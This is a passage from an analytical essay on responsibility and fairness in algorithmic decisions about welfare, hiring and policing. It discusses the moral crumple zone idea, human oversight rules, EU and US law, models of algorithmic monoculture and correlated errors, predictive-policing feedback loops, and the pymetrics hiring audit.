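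Sparrow extends his worry to people who take machine advice. He describes a fighter pilot who relies on software to label other aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the label is wrong. The caseworker is in a similar position. But even if we doubt that the pilot or the caseworker is responsible, whoever chose to make them rely on the machine's advice could still be.

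### The caseworker as crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human nearest an automated system can take the blame for what happened despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilots a specified time to take over in an emergency, although research had shown that people handle sudden handovers badly. By that definition the autopilot had not malfunctioned, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed. A contract that calls a score advisory has the same effect on a caseworker, because it makes every wrong decision the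 caseworker's mistake.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had reportedly been streaming a television show, so at least some of the blame was fair.

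Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish notes that the public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. She expects operators to become crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. Welfare errors usually come to light slowly, and after Robodebt the heaviest criticism fell on ministers and senior officials rather than on the staff who handled the letters. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and a handful of accidents cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

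An article on AIhub adds that the same people do the unnoticed work of preventing failures. If the caseworker clears twenty wrong flags a week, fewer people are harmed, and managers may credit the score for this.

### Rules that require a human

The usual remedy is human oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that call for it, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human review.

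Green argues that most research finds people cannot reliably do what these policies require, such as spotting a system's mistakes. If so, he says, the policies make matters worse, because they let an agency justify adopting a flawed system by pointing to a safeguard that doesn't work, and let vendors and managers shift blame to front-line staff. In the invented case, for example, the agency can truthfully tell parliament that a human approves every suspension, even if that check is unreliable.

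Green would require an agency to justify a system in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed human review works and that the algorithm improves decisions. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. He would reject any algorithm that violates fundamental rights, no matter how much review it receives.

Settling this dispute takes evidence as well as analysis of the word "oversight". Analysis can show that a reviewer who is given no reasons, no time and no power to change the outcome is not overseeing anything. Experiments and records are needed to find out how often real reviewers catch errors. They are also needed to test Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, which is true only if some agencies would otherwise have rejected or improved those systems. A weak check might be better than none, and Michigan's lower error rate for fraud findings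 that involved an employee is consistent with that.

### Dividing the responsibility

It helps to ask separately what each party in the invented case knew and what it could have changed.

| | Knew | Could change | Must answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Its data included few people with several employers | The data, the testing, the place of the warning | Selling a score it had barely tested on such people |
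| Agency | The warning, if anyone read the manual; the eight-minute limit | The threshold, the staffing, whether payment stops before a check | Cutting off income on weak evidence |
| Caseworker | A number and whatever eight minutes with the file revealed | One signature | Ignoring plain evidence in the file, if there was any |

The agency is most to blame because it had the most power to prevent the harm, and not having read the manual is a poor excuse for an institution that can stop people's income. The vendor is the next most to blame. The caseworker may have done nothing wrong, or may have overlooked three payslips that would have settled the matter.

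Suppose the vendor had tested the score carefully and the error came from a pattern nobody could have foreseen. Then perhaps no one is to blame for the score of 82. But the agency can still be blamed for choosing to stop payment before investigating. Institutions nearly always choose what happens after a flag, so I doubt that non-agentic systems create many true responsibility gaps.

### Closing the gap without finding fault

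Even where a gap exists, a society can decide in advance who will answer for the harm. Under strict liability, a company or agency pays whether or not it was at fault, which compensates the victim and gives whoever pays a reason to reduce errors. Whether victims are compensated still depends on which losses the law covers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to new products from 9 December 2026, covers software, but it compensates for injury, property damage and lost data, not for purely financial losses such as eleven weeks of missing benefit.

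The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes liability for compensation as only one part of responsibility, and an exclusive focus on it as overlooking answerability, the obligation to explain a decision. An agency could pay the cleaner without explaining its decision, keep the threshold at 70 and send the same letter to someone else the next day.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person could accept the responsibility beforehand, as one of the burdens of holding a prestigious office. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's objection that the officer would sometimes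 be held entirely responsible for actions over which he "had no control".

That objection is strong in the case of an autonomous bomber but much weaker in the case of a welfare agency, whose director can lower the number of flags, hire staff or switch the score off. Naming the director in advance would at least settle who is responsible, but it wouldn't help if the director lacked the budget or the access to the vendor's test results needed to find the fault.

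### Whether software makes discrimination easier to prove

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein were more optimistic in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), arguing that an algorithm leaves more to examine than a human decision-maker does. When a manager turns someone down, a court has to infer the motive from what the manager says, and the manager may be lying or may not know. With an algorithm, investigators can look at the data its builders chose, the outcome they trained it to predict and the inputs they allowed, and can run it again with one fact changed.

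Suppose an investigator re-enters the cleaner's file with the same total earnings from a single employer, and the score drops from 82 to 55. The claim crossed the threshold only because the cleaner had several employers. If women or migrants hold several jobs more often than other claimants, this may be indirect discrimination. The same test would not work on a caseworker, who would remember the file and might answer differently on another day.

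I find this argument persuasive about what is possible, but it depends on someone outside the company being able to run the test. Kleinberg and his co-authors acknowledge that the benefit requires rules that make firms keep the data and let others examine it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs could not get the vendor's own bias tests.

### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with safeguards. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

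Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a caseworker's signature would seem to take a decision outside it. The Court of Justice narrowed that exemption in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company (C-634/21). A bank had refused a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation and the bank could not give one because it would not know how the score worked, a gap that matches Nissenbaum's many hands problem almost exactly.

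Whether the ruling would help the cleaner depends on how often caseworkers follow the score. If they sign 299 of every 300 flagged files, they are clearly drawing strongly on it. If they reject a third, that is much less clear. SCHUFA calculated its scores itself, so if the welfare agency ran the vendor's software on its own claims, the agency would normally have to answer for the scores.

A second ruling, in February 2025 (C-203/22), concerned a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. For the cleaner, such an explanation could be "with one employer you would have scored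 55". A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that public bodies use to grant or withdraw benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits and override their output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but Green's objection applies here too, because a caseworker who is aware of the bias may still have only eight minutes to decide. Lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

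### Connecticut's rule on blaming the software

Connecticut has legislated against the excuse that a computer made the decision. The governor signed the law on 27 May 2026, according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*, and its rule for employers took effect on 1 October. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls the rule the strictest employer-liability provision in any US state.

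The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) provides that using an automated tool in an employment decision "shall not be a defense" to a discrimination complaint. An applicant still has to prove discrimination. The rule appears only in the provisions on employers, with no equivalent in the neighbouring ones on employment agencies and on aiding discrimination. It therefore leaves open the question in *Mobley* of whether the vendor is liable too.

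A court or the state's human rights commission "may consider" evidence of anti-bias testing, including how recent and thorough it was, what it found and how the employer responded. Good testing might help an employer, but it doesn't guarantee a favorable outcome. Ignoring bad results would presumably hurt the employer, and because this part of the law doesn't require testing, a cautious employer has some reason not to test.

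From October 2027, employers must also tell applicants before a decision that they are using such a tool, what kinds of personal data it will analyse and where the data came from. The notice must include the tool's trade name, so someone with twenty rejections could check whether the same product had screened all twenty applications. Vendors must give employers the information they need for the notice, though they can withhold trade secrets if they say they are doing so. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties.

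## Mathematical models of how one system's errors spread

An applicant who learns that one product screened all of their failed applications still does not know whether the employers' shared use of it did any harm. Much of the work on that question is mathematical. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models the strict form of algorithmic monoculture, in which every decision-maker uses the same algorithm. This model and its successors leave out nearly everything that happens in real hiring, but they show which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

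### Two employers and one algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a shared hiring algorithm can do damage even if it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. The usual warning about monoculture comes from farming, where a single crop does well until a disease kills all of it, but the damage they describe can occur without such a shock.

In their model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both employers, but neither employer can see it. An employer can have the candidates ranked by its own recruiter or by a vendor's algorithm, which makes fewer mistakes. The two recruiters make mistakes independently of each other, but the algorithm gives both employers the same ranking if both use it. The employers then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

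Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. For a recruiter, the probability of a ranking halves with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order, so the recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time. For the algorithm, the probability falls by a factor of 2.2 per pair, which raises that figure to 60%. (Statisticians call this way of describing errors the Mallows model. The values and accuracies are invented.) An employer can then expect a hire worth this much on average:

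| | Other employer uses a recruiter | Other employer uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

The algorithm is the better choice for each employer, whatever the other does. So both adopt it, and each gets 6.19 instead of the 6.21 they would have got if neither had adopted it. This is a version of Braess' paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

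The loss comes from the second hire. If both employers use the same list, the second one takes the second-ranked candidate, and a mistake in the list affects both choices. If they use separate recruiters, the second recruiter separately assesses a strong candidate whom the first underrated. In the example, the best candidate remains unhired 12.4% of the time if both employers use the algorithm and 11.6% of the time if both use recruiters.

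These differences are small, and the ones Kleinberg and Raghavan report are not much larger. They find a loss of about 4% in one case with three candidates, and a fall from 0.552 to 0.551 in another with three employers. The paradox also requires an algorithm that is only slightly better than the recruiters, because everyone gains from one that is much better. Under some other assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing an algorithm makes no difference or even helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare. This mechanism therefore poses little risk to employers, though it may pose more to applicants.

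### Rejection by every employer

If ten employers each reject 40% of applicants and decide independently, all ten will reject about 0.01% of applicants (0.4¹⁰), or roughly 100 people in a million. If all ten use the same algorithm, they all reject the same 40%, or 400,000 people in a million, even though each employer's rejection rate is unchanged.

The argument that this is unjust comes mainly from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and various co-authors, including the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. An odd rule that does little harm at one employer can shut a person out of work altogether if every employer applies it. An algorithm could do this while being accurate on average and passing every test for discrimination, because the people it misjudges may share only an unlucky pattern in their files.

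Few sectors use a single algorithm, so Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the definition to cover similar systems. They proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that more people will fail everywhere if institutions build their systems from the same parts, such as training data. To measure this, they divide the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means that no more people fail everywhere than expected. If two employers reject the same 40% of applicants, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.16, or 2.5. For the ten employers above, it is about 3,800.

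They tested the hypothesis on three algorithmic fairness datasets. Sharing training data reliably raised the measure, usually more for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed effects, which surprised them. Adapting only a small final layer produced more uniform failures than retraining the whole model, so two vendors that start from the same model won't necessarily reject the same people.

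The figure of 0.01% makes human recruiters look better than they are because it assumes that they decide independently. As Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, recruiters often want the same qualities and share the same prejudices. The human baseline is somewhere between 0.01% and 40%, but these figures aren't enough to locate it more precisely.

### The reply from a fixed number of jobs

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 model, has since become one of the exclusion argument's main critics. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that employers with the same ranking cannot all hire the person at the top. The first employer takes that person, the next takes the runner-up, and so on. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without work whether or not the employers share an algorithm.

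An individual's chances need not change either. Suppose two firms are hiring from candidates A, B and C, Firm 1 hires first, and nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely.

- If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings. C is left without a job in the two that put C last, which is 2 of 6.
- If each firm has its own, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C loses out if Firm 1 puts A first (two rankings) and Firm 2 puts B above C (three rankings), which makes six pairs. C also loses out if Firm 1 puts B first and Firm 2 puts A above C, which makes another six. That is 12 of 36.

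Either way, C's chance of being left out is one in three. With separate algorithms, a person can go jobless without being ranked last by all of them. For example, someone can come second on every list and still get no job if each firm has a different favourite.

The same reasoning applies to groups, but the result depends on how biased the algorithms are. If every available algorithm put some group at the bottom, sharing one would guarantee that a whole group was excluded, while a mixture might let in someone from each. If no algorithm was that biased, sharing one would ensure that no whole group was excluded, whereas a mixture could still exclude one by chance. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to detect in a single ranking.

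Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm would keep rejecting the same people year after year. Suppose two firms each hire one person. Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, so they hire A and C. The next year both firms reverse their rankings, and B is jobless again. If the firms shared an algorithm instead, a change in who it ranked last would always change who went without a job.

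### Where the exclusion argument still works

This reply assumes that the number of jobs is fixed and that each person can take only one. If every employer hired everyone who scored above 70, ten different algorithms would get more people into work than one. Hedden and Raghavan answer that this example just adds more jobs. That is a reasonable answer for hiring, but a poor one for a welfare benefit that has a fixed threshold and is open to anyone who qualifies. If every office used the same faulty eligibility score, more people would be left with nothing than if the offices used different scores.

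Accusations work differently because one person can receive several. If three agencies each wrongly flag 5% of the same 100,000 honest claimants and their errors are unrelated, about 14,300 people get at least one flag and about a dozen get all three. If the agencies share a fraud score, 5,000 people get all three flags and nobody else gets any. Either way, there are 15,000 false flags. Sharing the score harms fewer people but harms each of them more. For a family living on benefits, losing three payments at once is probably more than three times as bad as losing one.

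Interviews also differ from jobs because a strong candidate can collect ten of them. In Creel's view, applicants have a chance at a job only if their score guarantees that a human will consider them. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying that a sports team that missed the playoffs never had a chance at the title. They concede that an interview can bring practice and encouragement even without a job offer, and that some people may value human consideration for its own sake. If human consideration is worth having, there is a case for spreading it more evenly, and shared screening spreads it less evenly. The exclusion argument is therefore much stronger about whom a human considers than about who gets a job.

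In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) raise an objection that counting jobs does not answer. They borrow the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place through which people must pass to reach many opportunities. In their example, a society gives every reward to warriors and chooses them with one test at age sixteen. A second test would not create more warriors, but it would let through people with a different kind of talent, and people could choose which talent to develop. Hedden and Raghavan reply to this kind of worry that a good shared algorithm would reward many kinds of improvement. That is possible, but nobody can make every vendor build one.

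### Losing independent opinions

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously than exclusion. Even if the same number of people find work, employers may hire the wrong people. Ten independent assessments of a candidate contain more information than one assessment copied ten times, just as the average of many guesses at an object's weight is usually more accurate than a single guess.

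One remedy is to combine the algorithms into one, called an ensemble. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates whose scores contained random errors half as large as the typical spread in true ability. They compared three arrangements: one ordinary algorithm shared by all firms, a separate algorithm for each firm, and a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate scores. The averaged scores produced the best hires, the separate algorithms did nearly as well, and the ordinary shared algorithm did worst. Averaging ten scores with independent errors cuts the typical error to about a third, and every firm can use that average, whereas a firm with its own algorithm uses only one of the ten scores.

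So the objection applies only to sharing a poor algorithm. But somebody has to build the ten algorithms before anyone can average them. Combining human recruiters' judgements would mean asking all of them about every candidate, which is the work the software was supposed to save. Hedden and Raghavan admit that ensembles may be impractical. They put some faith in competition instead, because an employer that finds information its rivals ignore can hire good people they overlook.

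Averaging and competition both help less if the systems make the same mistakes. If *n* systems have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging them is worth about as much as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one language model answering forecasting questions had a correlation of 0.68, which made them equivalent to 1.4 uncorrelated systems. A market of ten such copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy working alone (70.2%).

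### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model should give the same answers. Agreement between models from rival companies would matter more, because an employer would then gain little diversity by switching vendors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. The models date from 2024 or earlier. If agreement has continued to rise with accuracy, today's best models agree even more often.

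Kim and colleagues then had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against job descriptions, and simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If they all used the same model, 75% would get none. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none, so using different models prevented much of the exclusion but far from all of it. Some of that 20% may have been rightly rejected, since a few résumés are a poor fit for any version of the job.

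When the simulation allowed each applicant only one job, employers' use of the same model had some advantages for applicants. Those who found work got jobs closer to their first choice, because the favoured applicants had many offers to choose from. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications, which helps people who lack the time to apply everywhere. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find work if employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used one model. Employers did worst with a single randomly chosen model and best with the latest models from five companies, because those models' accuracy made up for their tendency to agree.

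Two models can agree more often than their average accuracy would suggest, even if neither influences the other, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. If they were independent on every question, they would both be right or both be wrong 58% of the time. Now suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. The models still average 70%, but if they are independent within each half, they are now both right or both wrong on about 70% of questions.

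Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two sets of questions, allowing for difficulty, including how tempting each wrong answer is. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Their second experiment showed that the measured agreement also depends on which models are in the sample. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, there seemed to be almost no excess agreement, though these models presumably have a lot in common. This is because a question that every model in the sample gets wrong looks hard, even if the models get it wrong because of a shared defect. As they added models from other companies, the agreement among OpenAI's models became visible again.

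Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether there is a monoculture in one of the two datasets, which contains mostly well-known commercial models. They conclude that there is some in the other, which has 451 mostly open models, because the models cluster by who built them and not by what they are good at. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning as causes. These correlations are also hard to interpret, because errors can be correlated without such causes. For example, two forecasters who said "50%" before every toss of a coin would have perfectly correlated errors without having copied anything from each other.

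When twenty models reject the same applicant, the right remedy depends on the cause, even though the applicant is rejected either way. If the models share a defect, that is a reason to use more varied systems, but if the résumé is hard for any model to judge, a person has to review it. Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models and found real similarity between them, but also some variety from changes to the prompt. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, examined sets of equally accurate models and found that variety brought less benefit than expected from theory, partly because all the models treated some qualified people as risky.

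### Patrols that produce their own data

An error can also spread over time within one institution. Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that it discourages exploration. If the first few recruiters scroll past a candidate, a hiring platform may stop showing that candidate and never collect the data that would reveal its mistake. With several separate platforms, another may still show the candidate. In practice, most large platforms experiment a little, which reduces the problem. Predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, has the same problem in a purer form.

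Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the feedback loop with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts. Each ball is a recorded crime, red for the north and black for the south. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols that district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The model assumes that the officer finds crime at each district's true rate, that only the number of incidents counts and, at first, that only the officer reports crime.

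Even if crime is equally common in both districts, the patrols settle at a random split rather than at half and half. The likely splits depend on the balls in the urn at the start. If there is one of each colour, the north's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If old records give the north 60 balls and the south 40, the north's share will average 60% and will usually be between 50% and 70%. The software never detects that the districts have equal crime, because with 60% of the patrols, the north produces 60% of the new records, and these appear to confirm that it needed 60% of the patrols.

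Ensign and colleagues prove that if crime rates differ even slightly between two areas, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. Suppose an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to the north and 11% of visits to the south. A proportionate split would give the south 52% of patrols. If patrols start evenly split, 52% of new crime records come from the south. This raises its share of patrols, which raises its share of records again.

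But the south's share can grow very slowly. In the basic urn, if each district starts with 100 records, the south would need trillions of recorded crimes to reach even a 90% share. The loop runs much faster if the software discards old records, as real systems do. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with data from Oakland, California. A proportionate split would have sent 57% of patrols to the busier of two districts, but within 1,000 simulated days nearly all patrols were going there.

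Reports from residents weaken the loop considerably, because people phone the police from districts that officers are not visiting. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, giving residents' reports the same weight as officers' discoveries would lower the south's long-run share from 100% to about 54%, close to the correct 52%. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that some error remains, and in their simulations PredPol, a real program, still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many such reports. But the drift to 100% applies mainly to offences that the police discover themselves, such as drug possession, and much less to burglary, which victims usually report.

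The proposed correction is to discard records of crimes that officers discover, in proportion to how often officers visit each district. If 90% of patrols go north and 10% go south, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes officers discover in the north and 10% of those they discover in the south. If both districts have equal crime, the records kept are proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 in the north and 0.1 × 0.9 in the south, so the districts contribute equally. Residents' reports don't need this filter, but they must all be counted, including those from the district the officer did not visit. The police force can do this without access to the software's internals. In the Oakland simulations, the correction kept PredPol's predictions near the true rates, though they were still noisy.

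A police chief who sends officers to wherever they made the most arrests last year creates the same loop without a computer, so the model is not evidence that software made policing less fair. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate. If they search more people per visit in the north, or if residents in the south have given up calling the police, the filtered records will still be wrong, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may then fail.

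## Records and audits of systems in use: hiring, welfare and policing

The error rates in a mathematical model are assumptions. Measured error rates are scarce because vendors and agencies seldom share their data with outsiders. Even researchers and auditors with access can rarely tell how cases would have been decided without the system, since an office normally decides each case only once.

### Four million job applications

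An unusually large record comes from pymetrics, whose software recommends job applicants based on how they play a set of online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics allowed the company to make them remove confidential information but not to veto their findings.

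Each applicant plays 12 or 16 games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current staff in the role from random profiles in pymetrics' database. Applicants who play more like the staff get scores closer to 1, and a score above 0.5 becomes "recommend". The model therefore measures how closely applicants resemble people who already have the job, and the employer influences it mainly by choosing which of those people to include.

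On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for anyone to read them all. This assumption is reasonable but not certain. In earlier research they cite on smaller applicant pools, people whom software ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

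Under US employment guidance, a selection process has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most selected group's, by a statistically significant margin. Pymetrics passes this test when all positions are pooled. Its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 90%. The company's researchers had already published a similar result.

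But the guidance applies to each job separately, and pooling jobs can hide bias in one of them. Suppose ten positions each get 100 Black and 100 White applicants. For nine positions, the system recommends 60% of both groups. For the tenth, it recommends 60% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants. The pooled rates are 60% for White applicants and 57% for Black applicants, which looks harmless despite the large gap in the tenth position. When Bommasani and colleagues tested the positions one by one, they found many like the tenth.

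| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |

If every group had been recommended at the highest group's rate in the positions with adverse impact, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. These figures are corrected for the large gaps that appear by chance when hundreds of positions are tested. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions have an adverse impact on Black applicants. Sex made much less difference, with an adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one.

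The models were not given names or photographs, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model. The correction may not have carried over to the people who later applied, since a company can test a new model only on people whose data it already has. The figures cover only the 40% of applicants who stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect the figures to be too low as a result, because some positions were left with too few people to test.

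An adverse impact can start an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to show that the test serves a business need. Nobody outside the company knows whether these games predict good work. People also discriminate when they hire. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in around 7% of positions. That percentage is not directly comparable with the 10.6% figure, because the invented résumés were nearly identical, while real applicants differ in many ways.

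### Applicants whom every model rejected

The same data can be used to test the theory that shared algorithms repeatedly reject the same people. When a person is turned down everywhere they apply, researchers call it systemic rejection. Of the people who applied to exactly ten pymetrics positions, 4% were recommended for none.

As in *Picking on the Same Person*, the baseline is the rate that independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues in effect replace one applicant to three firms with three strangers, one applying to each firm, and calculate how often all three are rejected. If the firms reject 40%, 50% and 60% of applicants, the baseline is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%.

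The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% if every position had independently rejected the average 41.8%. The 4% figure for ten applications is further from chance, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so it describes about 21 people. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because it comes from more than 35,000 people.

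Part of the explanation is that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for every new application. If someone played badly because of a headache, every pymetrics employer they applied to for most of a year would use those results, a simple case of error amplification. In addition, 42 of the models served more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies that shared a model could get the same score twice, though very few people applied to such a pair.

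Some repeated rejections are correct, however, because a person who is wrong for one analyst job is often wrong for the next. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' suitability, so they compared the pymetrics results with the 83,000 invented applications. In that data, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. They concluded that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive of centralised screening.

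This comparison is weaker evidence than Bommasani and colleagues suggest. The economists wrote their résumés to be about equally attractive, and Bommasani and colleagues then treated résumés that shared a name and certain other details as one applicant. With no strong or weak candidates among these applicants, their rejections would look independent whoever did the screening. Real people with thin work histories might well be rejected by ten recruiters who had no connection to one another. The rate of systemic rejection when human recruiters screen real applicants is still unknown.

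At the researchers' request, pymetrics also ran a simulation to test whether people it had rejected everywhere they applied could have succeeded elsewhere. It ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, with usable results for 939 people. Each of them got recommendations from at least 52 models. The data therefore do not support the fear that a single vendor's software makes some people unemployable.

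Nobody applies for 495 jobs, though, and many would be in the wrong city or profession. The researchers therefore made a more realistic list for each person, consisting of the models that had screened anyone who shared at least one application with them. The lists averaged 145 models. Someone applying to positions at random from their list would need 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. A recommendation from a model only gets an applicant considered by a recruiter. Of the 3.4 million real applicants, 84% made a single application through pymetrics, and just 19 made 20 or more.

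This evidence covers only one vendor and one unusual method, while other vendors mostly screen résumés or videos. Comparable data from a larger vendor would help settle disputes like *Mobley v. Workday*, but no vendor has to provide it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access, partly because findings like theirs may discourage companies from doing so voluntarily.

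### New York's hiring law and its enforcement

New York City has tried to get some of these figures published. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains that Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, the results are public and candidates have received notice. The department has enforced the law since July 2023, almost entirely in response to complaints.

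In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the first two years of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Auditors called the city's public hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

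The department had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality and auditor independence. DLA Piper adds that the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, but Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to look for violations without a complaint or to find out why it receives so few complaints.

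As with lawsuits over hiring software, a low number of complaints may mean only that applicants don't know about the tools. Employers can also exempt themselves from the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that decides the tool's ranking is one factor among several doesn't have to publish anything.

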